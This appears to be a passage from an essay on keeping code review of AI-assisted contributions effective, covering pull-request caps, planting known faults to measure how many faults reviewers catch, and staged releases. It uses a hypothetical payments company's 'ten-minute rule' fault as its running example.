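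A limit on open pull requests caps how many changes can wait for review. The coding-tool project Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three open at once. If review takes two working days on average, a contributor can merge at most one and a half pull requests a day, however fast the agent is. If reviewers fall behind, the limit automatically slows contributors down.

Only three of the 188 countermeasures against poor AI contributions that Hora and colleagues found in the policies capped the number of pull requests, while 91 involved closing them with little or no review. Facebook's website builder Docusaurus instead asks contributors to get the team's approval before starting a significant change, which spares reviewers from reading 1,000 lines of code that the team doesn't want. Hora and colleagues counted these rules but didn't measure their effects.

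With a cap, some work waits or never gets done. Inside a company, a cap can also encourage people to approve pull requests unread, because each approval makes room for the next one. Developers waiting for a free slot will tend to prefer the colleague who approves quickest. The company therefore needs a way to tell whether reviewers are still careful.

### Planted faults

Planting known faults in pull requests is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Someone other than the reviewer adds a realistic fault, the reviewer checks the change as usual, and whoever added the fault removes it before the merge, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not when.

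The results also give a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. If they catch 8 of 20 planted faults (40%) and find 12 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 30 real faults (12 ÷ 0.4), of which they missed 18. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. Planting obvious typos would make reviewers look much better than they are, but inventing a fault as well hidden as the ten-minute rule takes time and knowledge.

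Twenty faults are also too few to measure the catch rate precisely. Catching 8 of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The uncertainty is even larger if several faults go to the same reviewer or into the same file, because those results aren't independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that its own result no longer held after correcting for this kind of clustering. A company should use planted faults to judge its review process over several months, rather than to rank individual reviewers after a week.

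Planted faults might also improve reviewing. People miss more targets when the targets are rare, and regular planted faults would give reviewers a reason to keep looking. But reviewers could learn to look for the kind of fault the company usually plants, or resent being tested by colleagues. No published trial appears to have tested the method on people reviewing code at work, though Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands shows that it can expose a problem that approval records don't reveal.

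The method measures how well reviewers catch faults, but it doesn't give them more time. If the payments company learned that its reviewers caught one in ten planted faults when they spent six minutes on each change, it would still have to decide whether to give them longer, though it would find it harder to tell customers that a person checks everything.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first, which limits the damage from the faults that reviewers will inevitably miss. This is the best established of these measures, and Google Cloud and Microsoft both use it. The company has to run two versions at once and wait longer for the full release.

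The ten-minute rule cost the cafés about $50,000 over three weeks. If only 5% of them had received it in the first week, and the company had noticed the problem by the end of that week, the cafés would have lost roughly $830.

How much anyone needs to understand a change beforehand also depends on whether it can be reversed. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude reversible, low-stakes actions from their argument about responsibility. But restoring the old code doesn't always reverse a change. The payments company could restore its code in minutes and still be unable to charge customers who left with a free second coffee. Kang defines reversibility by whether the firm can undo a change without harming customers, and by that definition the payments change is not fully reversible.

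Staging also helps only if someone notices the fault before the full release. Microsoft's gateway update got through a staged release because its fault appeared only under heavy load.

The payments company could miss its fault for a different reason. It would naturally compare how often shops with the old and new versions charge a customer twice within ten minutes. Shops with the new version would have almost no such charges, and because the change was meant to achieve this, the fault would look like a success. To find it, somebody would have to compare the payments with the sales recorded on the tills, and would first have to realise that some customers who were charged twice had bought a second coffee.
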